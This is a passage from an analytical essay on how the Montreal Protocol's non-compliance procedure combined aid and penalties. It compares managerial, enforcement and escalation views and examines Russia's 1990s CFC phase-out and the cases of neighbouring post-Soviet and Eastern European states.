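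The condition applied only to baseline data. Parties also had to report every year, but no money depended on those reports. In 1995 about half of the parties had not sent their figures for 1993. This comparison only weakly favours the escalation view, because a country reports its baseline once and can estimate it, while annual reports need a working office every year.

Penalties that depend on a country's own figures also give it a reason to revise them. In 1995 the Secretariat's figures put five developing countries above the limits on consumption per head, so they would lose Article 5 status. Kuwait said its halon figure contained a typing error. Lebanon disputed the UN population estimate, and the Committee advised using Lebanon's own. Both countries dropped back below the limit. Their corrections may have been right, but nobody outside the two governments seems to have checked.

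### How withheld help becomes a penalty

Suppose a country would have to spend 6 million dollars to convert its CFC factories, and the Fund offers it 7 million. If the Fund pays either way, the government gains 1 million by converting and 7 million by not converting. If the Fund pays only for completed conversions, the government gains 1 million by converting and nothing by refusing. The grant is the same size in both cases, but only the second gives the government a financial reason to convert.

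Withholding a grant is also easier for the other parties than cutting off trade, because it saves donors money and exporters don't lose sales.

There are two difficulties. First, a government without 6 million dollars cannot convert first and claim the money afterwards, so the Fund has to pay at least part of it in advance. The Fund can pay in instalments and ask for proof of each step before releasing the next instalment, but its influence shrinks with every payment and disappears after the last one. Second, a country that receives no grant, such as Israel, has no funding to lose.

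The second difficulty is that the people who hand out the money may not want to stop. Victor observed that the Fund and its agencies were mainly concerned with spending their budgets, and often shared the recipients' wish for steady funding. By the end of 1995, neither the Fund nor its agencies had ever brought a case of non-compliance to the Committee.

Rich governments had their own reasons for keeping the procedure mild. According to Victor, the United States became less keen on a strong procedure from 1990 because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the Fund. He thought strict commitments often need strong controls. But under the ozone treaty, strict commitments had made some governments more reluctant to accept them, because they doubted they could comply.

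### Why a regulator might start softly

The general theory of escalation comes from the regulation of companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite described an "enforcement pyramid". Inspectors start at its broad base by trying to persuade a company to fix a problem. If that fails, they move up to warning letters, then fines, then prosecution, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company cooperates, they move back down.

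Ayres and Braithwaite gave several reasons for starting with persuasion. It is cheap, so an agency can save its lawyers for the few companies that won't comply without them. Punishing managers who meant to comply can make them resentful, and they may then do no more than the law requires. A penalty also looks fairer if the agency has already tried persuasion. But they thought persuasion worked best when both sides knew that the agency could escalate to penalties. They drew partly on the kind of repeated game that Downs and colleagues used.

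Starting with help also gives the other parties information. Suppose 100 governments are in breach, and 80 cannot comply without help while 20 could comply but prefer not to. If the parties penalise all 100 at once, they punish four governments that needed help for every one that chose to break the rules.

Now suppose that the parties offer help first, and that it brings 72 of the 80 back into compliance, but only 2 of the 20. That leaves 26 governments in breach, of which 18 are there by choice:

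18 / (8 + 18) = 69%

A penalty at this stage is much more likely to fall on the right government. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever help works better on governments that cannot comply than on those that choose not to.

The drawback of helping first is that the 18 governments go on breaking the rules while everyone waits to see whether the help works. Under the ozone procedure, the parties may need almost three years just to reach a first decision. A government can also stall by accepting the help and promising to improve.

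Ayres and Braithwaite also warned against having only one drastic penalty. If an agency can do nothing between sending a letter and closing a factory, it will rarely close the factory, and companies will know this. The ozone treaty's indicative list has a similar gap between cautions and suspension. The parties could fill it by suspending a single right for a limited time, which item C allows, but the list describes no smaller steps.

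The comparison with companies has a limit. A factory owner cannot opt out of the safety law, but a government can leave a treaty.

### The European Union's ladder

Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist, applied the idea to states in *Paths to Compliance* (2002). He argued that the European Union (EU) gets its members to follow its laws by combining management and enforcement in what he called a "management-enforcement ladder".

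The European Commission, the EU's executive, learns of breaches from its own checks and from complaints by citizens and companies. It first discusses the problem with the government. If that fails, it sends a formal letter, then an opinion that sets out the breach and a deadline, and finally takes the government to the EU's Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has been able to fine a government that ignores a ruling. It first did so in 2000, ordering Greece to pay 20,000 euros a day until it dealt with a waste dump in Crete.

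The EU also helps by giving poorer members money and sometimes extra time, and Commission officials meet national officials to work through many cases. Governments settle most cases long before they would reach the Court. Tallberg also looked at other international agreements and concluded that those with both kinds of tools tended to do better than those with only one.

The early settlements fit the escalation view, but they do not show that the fines caused them. Before 1993, when the Court could not impose fines, governments also settled most cases early. The EU has other advantages the ozone treaty lacks, including national courts that apply its law and a Commission that can investigate without waiting for governments' own reports. Leaving the EU is also very expensive, so a government that dislikes a ruling has little choice but to deal with it.

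### Kyoto and Paris

The two main climate agreements each have only part of this system. The Kyoto Protocol had an advisory branch and an enforcement branch that could impose consequences. The enforcement branch worked fairly well on reporting. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from the treaty's carbon markets because Greece's system for estimating its emissions was inadequate. Greece fixed the system and was trading again by the end of the year.

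Canada was a harder case. Its emissions were far above its target, so it could expect Kyoto's penalty of extra cuts in the next period. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and its environment minister put the cost of meeting the target at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

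A larger penalty would not have helped if leaving cost a country less than complying. Suppose complying costs 10, the penalty costs 15 and leaving costs 5. The country leaves, and would do so even if the penalty were 30. If leaving costs 20, it complies. Kyoto had no trade measures against countries outside it, whereas a country that left the ozone treaty would face the ban on trade with non-parties.

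But fear of penalties does not explain every withdrawal. Canada also complained that Kyoto did not bind the largest emitters. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no penalties, yet the United States has now left it for the second time (The Straits Times, *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed*, 2026).

Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a national climate plan every five years. A compliance committee, known as PAICC, follows up when plans or reports are missing, but it must be "non-punitive". It can talk to a government, help it approach sources of finance, suggest a plan of action and record the facts. It has no fund of its own. At its July 2026 meeting, it said it was consulting governments only by video because it lacked money.

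The latest plans were due in February 2025. PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) shows that 45 of the 194 parties still had not submitted one by 10 July 2026, down from 130 in October 2025 and 55 in March 2026. C2ES, an American climate think tank, credits the committee with a significant increase in compliance. The climate summit in November 2025 probably also helped, because it gave governments a separate reason to finish their plans.

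The committee has been slow to put pressure on parties that do not answer its questions. PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) shows that in March, 28 parties had not replied despite several reminders. Members disagreed about whether to name these parties publicly and put off the decision. By July, 12 parties had still not replied, and the members disagreed again.

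In September the committee finally decided to publish names. It named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in its annual report and invited them to a meeting in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, a summary of reporting by Climate Home News. When they were named, they were the only parties that had sent neither a plan nor a progress report and had never replied. The number of silent parties had fallen from 12 to three while the committee considered whether to name them. The prospect of publicity may have helped, but the committee had also invited all 12 to a consultation.

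This record is some evidence that countries can act without the threat of a penalty. But submitting a plan, like sending baseline data to the Ozone Secretariat, takes little effort, and the committee has no say over what the plan contains. The Straits Times reported a UN estimate that the plans submitted by August 2026 would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, whereas limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%.

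### When cases should move and when they should stall

If the escalation view is right, a country that misses its target should make progress when the other parties tie assistance to benchmarks, the dated steps in its plan of action, and when it believes their cautions. If either is missing, the case should stall. The three views differ most when a country faces only help or only a threat:

| What the country faces | Managerial approach | Enforcement approach | Escalation approach |
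|---|---|---|---|
| Help, but no credible penalty | Nearly all return to compliance | Those that profit from the breach continue | Willing governments return; the rest stall |
| A credible penalty, but no help | Those short of money or staff stay in breach | Most return | Those short of money or staff stall |
| Both | Return | Return | Return |

The bottom row is the least useful for testing the views, and it is also the most common in the ozone treaty's recent decisions.

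The escalation view is hard to disprove. If a country complies after receiving help, the first stage was enough. If it complies after a warning, the threat worked, and if it never complies, supporters can say that the threat was not credible. A fair test must judge credibility by what the government could see at the time. Mauritania faced a draft decision that was ready for adoption and would have cut off its funding. A standard caution is much weaker evidence of a credible threat, especially if it was issued before November 2025, because until then the parties had never followed one with a suspension.

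## What brought Russia back into compliance

Russia exceeded the treaty's limits from 1996, and its factories kept making CFCs and halons until the end of 2000. During those years the other parties recommended aid for Russia, attached conditions to it and limited some of the country's exports. Much of Russian industry had already collapsed. Supporters of all three views can cite the case as evidence, so the timing of each step matters.

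### A deadline brought forward

Russia inherited most of the Soviet industry that made ozone-depleting substances. Factories in Russia made 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes in 1990, according to Russian figures cited in *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996), a legal analysis of the case. They were also the main supplier for at least 20 other economies in transition. In 1992, Russia produced 74,513 ODP tonnes, about a tenth of the world's output, and consumed 48,929, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) on its ozone project there.

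Russia ratified the 1990 London amendment in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's end. It did not ratify the amendment that the parties adopted that November, but an adjustment from the same meeting still bound it to phase out CFCs and two industrial solvents by 1 January 1996.

Russia stayed within its limits until the end of 1995. It said this was because production had slumped, and that the surviving factories still used the same chemicals. It then had to choose between holding back its industry, importing expensive substitutes and breaking the treaty. According to Victor, some observers suspected that Russia had already broken the ban on halons, although its own data showed that it had not.

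### Five governments ask for more time

Russia first warned the parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine jointly gave the same warning. On 24 May the Russian government issued a decree on its first steps to carry out the treaty, and on 26 May the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, sent the parties a message about Russia's difficulties. Victor reported that the five governments meant to ask the Meeting of the Parties directly for a five-year grace period.

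The request went to the Implementation Committee instead. UNEP's record of the Committee's meeting shows that on 25 August 1995 it decided to treat the joint statement and Chernomyrdin's message as a self-submission under paragraph 4 of the non-compliance procedure. Russia had not described them that way, and Werksman called the decision bold.

The five governments wanted the parties to change their obligations. The paragraph 4 label instead left those obligations in place and allowed the parties to respond with any measure on the indicative list, including suspension. Russia, a member of the Committee that year, did not protest. It attended the meeting and answered questions.

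The submissions were not entirely voluntary either. Victor noted that the Global Environment Facility (GEF), the main source of aid for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, wanted the Committee and the parties to approve the three countries' compliance plans before it paid for more projects there.

### What the Committee asked for

In August Russia was the only one of the five countries that had not sent its data, so it was already in breach of its duty to report. Its representative said that several agencies held the figures, and that Russia could only estimate imports and exports because the borders between the former Soviet republics had no strict controls until 1995. An expert from the treaty's technical panel expected Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to be about four years late, and Bulgaria and Poland about two.

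The Committee called the Russian decree a first step, but not enough for a recommendation. It asked for production and consumption data, a list of recycling plants and a schedule for returning to compliance. It also raised the possibility of a penalty four months before Russia missed the deadline, saying that its recommendations could include limits on trade in new or recycled chemicals between Russia and other developed countries.

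The Committee met again in Vienna on 27 and 29 November and 1 December. Russia had sent a timetable for ending production in 2000, but little information on consumption or exports. The Secretariat pointed out that Russia was openly planning a breach in this timetable. Russia asked for four extra years for CFCs and the two solvents, and three for halons. The halon request is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that it was already obeying the halon ban.

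Russia's representative said that the country's regulatory system had stopped working in 1991, leaving companies free to pursue their own interests. They had developed "lucrative" production for use at home and for export, and some found it more profitable to sell recycled chemicals abroad than in Russia. He said that the country had the expertise to make substitutes but lacked the money. According to UNEP's record, he warned that without aid even the four-year delay might not be enough.

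The Committee's president, Hugo Schally of Austria, replied that neither the Committee nor the Meeting of the Parties could grant a formal grace period. A World Bank official argued that exports were now a bigger problem than Russia's own use, which was falling. He said nobody could control the exports without controlling production, and he suggested yearly progress reports because aid from the Bank and GEF would depend on progress. GEF's representative said GEF was waiting for the Committee's opinion of Russia's plan before going ahead with a project.

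Russia then left the discussion, as paragraph 11 required, and the other nine members met in private. Bulgaria stayed, although it had signed the joint statement. Russia accepted the first seven paragraphs of the resulting draft and rejected the paragraphs on trade and on conditions for aid. The Committee sent the whole draft to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's agreement.

### The Vienna decision

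The parties met in Vienna from 5 to 7 December 1995 and adopted the draft largely intact. The text in UNEP's *Decision VII/18* has nine paragraphs:

| Paragraphs | What the parties decided |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | They endorsed the Committee's treatment of the joint statement and the May message as a self-submission, and noted its talks with Russia |
| 3 | Russia complied in 1995, but they expected it to be in breach in 1996 |
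| 4–5 | They acknowledged Russia's efforts to supply data and stressed that the phase-out was urgent |
| 6–7 | Russia had promised details on its political commitment, funding, timetable and enforcement, and would send more by the end of January 1996 |
| 8 | Russia may export to certain former Soviet republics and must prevent re-exports |
| 9 | They recommended aid, on conditions |

Paragraph 8 is the strangest part. It allowed Russia to export controlled substances to parties that had developed-country obligations and belonged to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics. Russia had to make sure that none of these exports went on to any other party. This permission makes sense only if other exports were forbidden, but the parties did not say so. They also did not mention direct exports to developing countries, which the treaty allowed for those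 countries' "basic domestic needs".

The parties had reason to exempt the CIS because the technical panel had warned that a complete ban would encourage smuggling, and that idle factories in states outside the treaty, such as Tajikistan, might start up to fill the gap. But several developing countries wanted to bar Russia from selling to the developing world, where their own producers competed with it. The Philippines, speaking for the developing countries' group, proposed the ban on re-exports. Werksman described the result as an ambiguous compromise.

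The 2025 trade measure against North Korea counts as the first suspension because of this ambiguity. Victor noted that on one reading the parties had already used substantial trade sanctions in 1995, and Werksman thought that any ban on Russia's trade had to rest on item C of the indicative list. But the parties never declared a suspension of Russia's rights, and Schally described the paragraph as an exemption in Russia's favour.

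In paragraph 9, the parties recommended aid in consultation with the ozone secretariats and the Committee. Russia was to report every year on its progress against the timetable it had submitted. The reports had to cover its trade with CIS members and developing countries, so that the parties could check whether it was making more for developing countries than the treaty allowed. If questions arose about the reports or Russia's actions, payments should wait until Russia had settled them with the Committee.

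The parties had no authority over the GEF, so they could only recommend these conditions. But the GEF had already said it would follow the non-compliance procedure, which gave the Committee considerable influence over whether Russia received its grants. Russia did not get its grace period, but in practice the parties let it follow its own timetable.

### Russia's objections

Russia argued in Vienna that the parties were exceeding their powers. It said they had to follow the indicative list in order, with assistance first, then cautions, then trade measures, but had started with the harshest option by restricting its exports. The list does not require any order. Russia's argument resembled the escalation approach, though here the country in breach was using it as a defence.

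Werksman pointed out stronger objections that Russia could have raised. The parties had not yet found Russia in breach, since the deadline was still weeks away. The export limit seemed to cover chemicals that Russia had never agreed to control. Russia also had to prevent re-exports by companies in other countries, even though it had no authority over them.

Russia also demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the objection in the report. Werksman called this "consensus minus one". The parties had done it only once before, in 1994, when Japan had a technical reservation about the Multilateral Fund's legal status. The practice covers a lone objector, whereas in the 2025 dispute over Committee seats Russia had Kyrgyzstan's support.

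Russia had also argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, although Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment. It called the Soviet collapse a case of *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to comply with a treaty. International law also has a narrow rule for a "fundamental change of circumstances". Werksman found legal opinion too divided to say whether either rule would excuse Russia. He noted that nobody argued the point in detail, and concluded that Russia was seeking sympathy and did not mean to leave the treaty.

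Russia had a better case on fairness. The 1992 climate convention gave economies in transition some flexibility and excused them from financing poorer countries. The ozone treaty required Russia to pay into the Multilateral Fund, although by some calculations its income per head was lower than Brazil's, and Brazil could receive money from the Fund. By April 1996 Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million. But Russia was also lobbying to join the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, while asking to be treated like a developing country.

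After the vote was refused, Russia reserved the right to reconsider how it would carry out the Protocol. Less than three months later, on 26 February 1996, its environment minister formally reaffirmed its commitments. He also reported new export restrictions and a licensing system meant to stop re-exports.

### Five years in breach

In May 1995 GEF's council accepted a first set of Russian projects, on the understanding that Russia would present its phase-out programme to the parties and explain how it would deal with its debt to the Multilateral Fund. The council then put further ozone projects on hold, mainly because developing countries feared that economies in transition would use up GEF's money while failing to pay into the Fund.

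After the Vienna meeting, the GEF council asked for the Committee's opinion. In March 1996 the Committee recognised that Russia had taken important steps and advised GEF to look favourably on the projects, but it also asked Russia more questions. The council approved the second set of projects on condition that the Ozone Secretariat confirmed it had received satisfactory answers.

In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, adopted in 1996, the parties declared Russia in breach from 1 January of that year and noted its considerable progress. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, they noted that since July 1996 Russia had exported only to CIS members and developing countries. They cited the Vienna decision as the basis for this, so they evidently did not read it as a ban on sales to developing countries. Small quantities of Russian chemicals had also reached other developed countries in 1996. The parties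 expected another breach in 1997 and recommended that aid continue.

In 1998 the parties recorded the size of Russia's first breach in UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Russia consumed 13,955 ODP tonnes in 1996, none of it for exempted uses, when its limit for all other uses was zero. Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. The parties now reviewed the case every year, but they did not add a caution or a new penalty in 1997.

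The GEF approved up to 60 million dollars for Russia in three instalments and spent 52.4 million. The first grant took effect on 29 September 1996. Most of the money paid for new equipment in factories that used CFCs, mainly those making spray cans and refrigeration equipment. The companies contributed another 24.3 million.

The conversion plans shrank as industry contracted. GEF expected its second instalment to convert nine factories and eliminate 11,438 tonnes of consumption a year, but the World Bank, which managed the project, reported that the instalment ended up covering four factories and 4,840 tonnes. By the time the money arrived, most makers of household refrigerators had collapsed, and the Bank judged only one fit for a grant. Altogether the conversions eliminated 8,968 ODP tonnes of yearly consumption, about 18% of the 1992 level.

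### Paying the factories to close

The GEF's project at first left out the factories that made the chemicals. The World Bank realised that users would not switch while they could still buy cheap Russian CFCs, and that producers would keep selling unless somebody paid them to stop. It organised a separate plan, the Special Initiative for ODS (ozone-depleting substances) Production Closure.

Ten governments met in Moscow on 7 October 1998 and pledged 19 million dollars, as the environmental news site edie reported in *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The ten were Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. The World Bank and Russia later signed an agreement for 26.2 million dollars, of which 8.5 million came from the Global Environment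 Facility. Most of the money was compensation for seven companies.

The companies were paid only after inspectors confirmed that the plants had closed, and the Bank agreed to monitor them for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Production stopped at the end of 2000, and by mid-2001 the companies had permanently shut down their capacity to make the chemicals.

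| Year | Russian production (ODP tonnes) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 74,513 | Parties move the final date to 1996 |
| 1998 | 14,196 | Donors pledge money for closure |
| 1999 | 18,778 | |
| 2000 | 28,975 | Production stops at the end of the year |

Production doubled in the last two years before closure, according to the Bank's report, which does not explain the rise. Customers may have been stocking up, or the factories may have been recovering along with the rest of the economy. If the companies thought higher output would bring more compensation, the plan itself may have encouraged them to produce more.

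Even in 2000 the factories used only about a fifth of their capacity, which was 140,000 ODP tonnes a year. The closure money came to about 90 cents per kilogram of that year's output:

26.2 million dollars / 28.975 million kg = 0.90 dollars per kg

The GEF spent about $4.50 on equipment for users for each kilogram of yearly consumption eliminated, so closing the factories was much cheaper.

The World Bank concluded that Russia had substantially complied by the end of 2000, only a year late. Production ended a year late under the timetable the parties had agreed in London in 1990, but five years late under the 1996 deadline, which also bound Russia.

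### How much each explanation accounts for

Industrial collapse accounts for most of the fall in consumption. Between 1992 and 1996, consumption dropped by 71%, from 48,929 to 13,955 ODP tonnes, and the GEF's first grant took effect only in the last three months of that period. The exact drop is uncertain because the treaty subtracts exports when calculating consumption, and Russia had admitted it could not fully track its exports. But errors in the export figures probably don't explain such a large drop, since production also fell by 81% between 1992 and 1998.

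Collapse does not explain why production ended. Output was rising quickly, and without the closure plan the factories could have used their spare capacity to make almost five times as much as they did in 2000.

The closure money is the best explanation for the end of production. Production stopped on the schedule that the donors had paid for, and companies that had been making money from CFCs gave up the equipment for good. Shutting a plant takes little expertise, so the money, unlike training for customs officers or replacement machinery, helped by giving companies a reason to act. The government also banned production, but without the money it might have found the ban very hard to enforce.

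Paying after closure also avoided the weakness of paying in advance, which is that a company can take the aid and keep using CFCs. One Russian company, Altaivitaminy, did this after accepting new machines for making medical sprays. When the GEF project closed in 2004, the Bank was considering whether Russia should return some of the money.

The threat of withholding funds worked best at getting Russia to report data and control exports. Russia supplied its missing data once its plan, and therefore its grants, depended on them. It announced export controls while GEF was deciding on the second instalment. The threat did much less to reduce production. GEF kept approving money although Russia was in breach every year, and a dispute over the Multilateral Fund caused the longest delay. But the conditions required Russia to follow its own timetable, which ran to 2000, so GEF had no reason to stop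 paying while Russia kept to it.

The export limits had a weaker effect. Russia could still sell to its neighbours and to developing countries, and its output grew while the limits were in force. Smuggling was widespread. Werksman cited an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled everything the EU was allowed to make that year. The limits may have helped indirectly by making the factories less valuable and their owners more willing to accept compensation, but I know of no evidence that tests this.

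Concern for its reputation helps explain why Russia stayed in the treaty and kept answering questions. It repeatedly declared its commitment and depended on the goodwill of the governments that financed it. In 1999, while Russia was still in breach, a Russian presided over the parties' meeting in Beijing. He directed the office that ran GEF's project in Russia. Russia would also have lost its lawful markets in developing countries if it had left, as Barrett's account of the trade ban would predict. But reputation cannot explain when the factories closed, because Russia had cared about its standing since 1992.

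### What the case says about the three views

The managerial approach fits the start of the case well. Russia announced its breach more than a year in advance, attended the meetings and blamed a collapse that had clearly happened. The government could not control its borders or its companies, and CFC users could not afford the equipment they needed. The approach fits the government's own effort less well. The World Bank rated the outcome of its project satisfactory but Russia's performance unsatisfactory, and noted that the government had contributed no money of its own.

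The enforcement approach is right about the companies, which made CFCs while it was profitable and stopped when they were given a financial reason to close. Yet no penalty forced Russia back into compliance. It exceeded its limit of zero for five years, and the main consequences were yearly reviews, questions and a partial limit on exports. A supporter could reply that the threat of losing the grants was the penalty, but GEF never cut them off, so the case cannot show how Russia would have responded to losing them.

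The escalation approach fits the parties' combination of help and pressure better than it fits the order in which they used them. They recommended aid and restricted exports in the same decision, before the breach had begun and without issuing a caution. They became milder as Russia cooperated. In 1997 they encouraged more aid and did not repeat the conditions of 1995, which resembles a step back down Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

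One forecast complicates all three accounts. Werksman reported that the technical panel's expert expected Russia to be up to four years late without financial assistance, but Russia was five years late even with it. This is probably because the forecast was too optimistic, not because the aid achieved nothing. In 1995 the panel was looking at a shrinking market and could not have foreseen that production would double after 1998.

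The companies' accounts would be better evidence. If a factory earned 30 cents of profit on each kilogram, compensation of 90 cents was worth three years' profit, and its owners had good reason to close it willingly. If it earned $1.50, the compensation was worth about seven months' profit, and the government's ban, or fear of losing other aid, must have mattered more. The minutes of the Russian ministries that agreed to the ban would show which of these factors they discussed.

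Russia's later record is another test of what the project achieved. GEF's project ended in June 2004, and the Bank worried that no Russian agency had committed itself to the licensing and reporting work that the grant had paid for. If Russia then met its HCFC limits without foreign money, the project had probably built lasting capacity, but if it missed them, the grants had mainly paid to close seven companies' plants. Belarus and Ukraine offer a further comparison because they received similar decisions from the parties in 1995 but had no CFC factories to close.

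## Other post-Soviet and Eastern European states

Russian CFC production stopped once donors paid the factories to close. Most of Russia's neighbours had no CFC factories and bought CFCs from Russia, but they faced the same 1996 deadline with similar equipment. They differed in when they could get aid, whether they hoped to join the European Union and whether the parties cautioned them. UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002) records the Committee's advice on each state and what followed.

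### The four that joined Russia's statement

Poland met the deadline, although the technical panel's expert had forecast a delay of about two years for both Poland and Bulgaria. Poland's representative told the Committee in August 1995 that the country would probably comply in 1996, despite doubts about the supply of substitutes, and the parties accepted his word. In 1996 Poland used less than the amount the parties had exempted for its essential uses.

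Bulgaria exceeded its limits in 1996 and 1997 and appeared to be back within them in 1998, as the expert had forecast. Its excess in 1997 was 1.6 ODP tonnes of halons, which would be only 160 kilograms if it was all halon-1301. The parties did not decide the case until late 1999, and they still issued a caution.

Belarus had sent nearly all its data, but in 1995 the Committee still raised the possibility of trade restrictions, as it had with Russia. After Belarus approved a national phase-out programme, the GEF agreed to fund its projects. Belarus consumed about 600 ODP tonnes in 1996. In 1998 the Committee asked for a plan with benchmarks, and Belarus sent a list of foreign-funded projects instead. On 13 November, three days before its representative appeared before the Committee, its cabinet adopted a resolution to end consumption by 2000. Victor had seen earlier invitations to the Committee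 prompt similar action.

Ukraine's consumption nearly doubled, from 767 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 1,470 in 1996, the first year in which its limit was zero. Part of the rise may reflect better counting, since the parties praised Ukraine for working with its customs service to improve the data. Ukraine promised to finish its phase-out by 2002 but also asked to keep importing until 2010 to service existing refrigerators, which the parties refused.

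### Late arrivals

When the Soviet Union broke up, several of the new states were outside the treaty. In August 1995 the Committee pointed out that the trade bans applied to them, and that any party trading with them would itself be in breach. Azerbaijan joined in June 1996, Estonia in October 1996 and Tajikistan in January 1998. The final deadline for CFCs in developed countries had already passed, so Azerbaijan and Estonia were in breach almost as soon as they joined.

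These governments joined the treaty although they could not comply with it. Barrett argued that a government that doesn't want to comply can stay out, but the trade ban gave these governments a reason to join. Aid gave them another, since GEF money for large projects went only to countries that had ratified the London Amendment of 1990.

This condition was a problem for Latvia and Lithuania, which had joined the Protocol in 1995. Ratifying the amendment would have required them to pay into the Multilateral Fund, an estimated $143,000 for Latvia and $148,000 for Lithuania in 1996. Both said they could not afford it, and the Committee replied that the aid would be worth far more. In 1997 a GEF representative said that the GEF could start approving projects once it had a timetable for ratification, but could not release money until the country ratified.

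Both governments then supplied timetables. Lithuania promised to ratify by September 1997 and did so in February 1998. Latvia promised to ratify by October 1997 and did so in November 1998, two weeks before the Committee discussed its case. The condition worked, but it took more than two years, even though the terms favoured both governments. This may be partly because the contributions would have come out of the state budget at once, while most of the grants would have gone to companies later.

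Consumption fell without investment money from abroad. Latvia's fell from 711.5 ODP tonnes in 1995 to about 343 in 1996, and Lithuania's from 428 to 295. Lithuania told the Committee that economic turmoil was a substantial reason. Latvia had also taxed imports and made agreements with its industry. Most of Latvia's remaining use was in spray cans, where substitutes would have saved users money. Companies that keep paying for the more expensive chemical probably lack information or the cash to convert, which supports the managerial view.

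### The states compared

The table covers eleven states that received decisions between 1995 and 1999. UNEP's record ends in 2000, so for most of them the last column gives the government's or the parties' target date. The record does not include the amounts the GEF paid.

| State | First decision | Consumption in 1996 (ODP tonnes) | GEF aid | Caution | Return to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
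| Poland | 1995 | Within its exemptions | Not mentioned | No | Never in breach |
| Bulgaria | 1995 | 1.6 (1997) | Proposed by 1995 | 1999 | Apparently 1998 |
| Czech Republic | 1996 | 49.6 | Not mentioned | No | Expected in 1997 |
| Belarus | 1995 | 600 | Projects approved | 1998 | Planned for 2000 |
| Ukraine | 1995 | 1,470 | Projects approved | 1998 | Planned for 2002 |
| Lithuania | 1996 | 295 | Planning only, until it ratified in 1998 | 1998 | Planned for 2001 |
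| Latvia | 1996 | 343 | Planning only, until it ratified in 1998 | 1998 | Planned for mid-2001 |
| Estonia | 1998 | 36.5 | Had not met the ratification condition in 1998 | 1998 | Planned for 2002 |
| Azerbaijan | 1998 | 962 | Recommended in 1998 | 1998 | Planned for 2001 |
| Uzbekistan | 1998 | 272 | Recommended in 1998 | 1998 | Planned for 2002 |
| Turkmenistan | 1999 | 29.6 | Project running to 2003 | 1999 | Planned for 2003 |

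Countries that received aid earlier did not clearly return to compliance earlier. The GEF approved projects for Belarus and Ukraine well before Latvia and Lithuania could receive investment money, yet the planned dates for return overlap between the two pairs. Ukraine's consumption rose while that of the two Baltic states fell. This counts against the idea that lack of money alone determined the pace, though aid may still have helped, since Belarus and Ukraine had larger economies to convert and might have done worse without it. By 2000 the GEF considered its work in the region largely complete and planned no further support, although several states had not finished. The Committee asked the parties to seek an explanation.

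Six of the eleven states, Poland, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and the three Baltic states, had applied to join the EU by early 1996 and would have to adopt its environmental law. Poland, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic finished phasing out ozone-depleting substances by 1998, or expected to, ahead of every former Soviet republic. But the Baltic states planned to finish between 2001 and 2002, no sooner than Belarus or Azerbaijan. Latvia also consumed nearly five times as much of these substances per head in 1996 as Ukraine.

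Having been a Soviet republic therefore predicts lateness better than having no prospect of EU membership. The former republics had to set up their own ministries and customs borders after 1991, and they relied on Russian suppliers. The EU may still have had some influence. Slovenia, a former Yugoslav republic that had applied to join, asked in 2000 to give up its developing-country status under the treaty, along with the later deadlines and access to the Multilateral Fund that came with it.

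### Did the cautions matter?

In November 1998 the parties issued cautions in nearly identical words to Russia and seven of the states in the table. They made much the same offer and threat as in the 2025 decisions, but tied both to the dates each government had promised.

The parties did not caution the Czech Republic, although it had broken three different limits in three years. In 1994 it exceeded the halon limit to keep special cooling equipment running in its chemical industry. In 1995 it imported 11.16 ODP tonnes of methyl bromide, a fumigant, against a limit of 6.0. It used most of that the next year, when it imported none, so its average was 5.58 tonnes a year and the parties took no action. In 1996 it imported CFCs, partly for asthma inhalers, without first getting the exemption it needed. The Committee warned that another breach would lead it to recommend specific action, but in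 November 1998 the parties only asked for a yearly review.

Estonia consumed less ozone-depleting substances than the Czech Republic in 1996, but Estonia was cautioned and the Czech Republic was not. This is probably because the Czech Republic expected to comply from 1997, while Estonia planned to exceed its limits until 2002. Bulgaria does not fit this explanation, because it was cautioned after it had apparently returned to compliance.

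Nearly every state still in breach received a caution at the same time, so there is no good comparison group for measuring the cautions' effect. The timing suggests the effect was small, since Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had made large cuts by 1996, two years before the cautions. When Estonia later missed a benchmark and Turkmenistan departed from its schedule, the Committee wrote to ask why. The promise to consider item C led to no action in either case during the period that UNEP's record covers.

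The cautions threatened to cut off a supply of CFCs that was about to end anyway. In their 1998 decisions, the parties told several governments to hurry because the Russian factories, their main source, were due to close by 2000. By paying for that closure, donors cut off supply to the whole region, roughly as item C would have done one country at a time. Russia's neighbours had no vote on it. The supply did not end immediately, because customers could go on buying from old stock. In late 2000 the Committee expressed serious concern that Russia had stockpiled large amounts of CFCs before the closure.

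This makes it hard to credit the procedure with the phase-out in these countries. The procedure's clearest contribution was to turn vague promises into dated limits that the Committee could check, such as Estonia's schedule of 23 ODP tonnes by the start of 1999, 14 by 2000 and zero by 2002.

### Kazakhstan's plan to 2030

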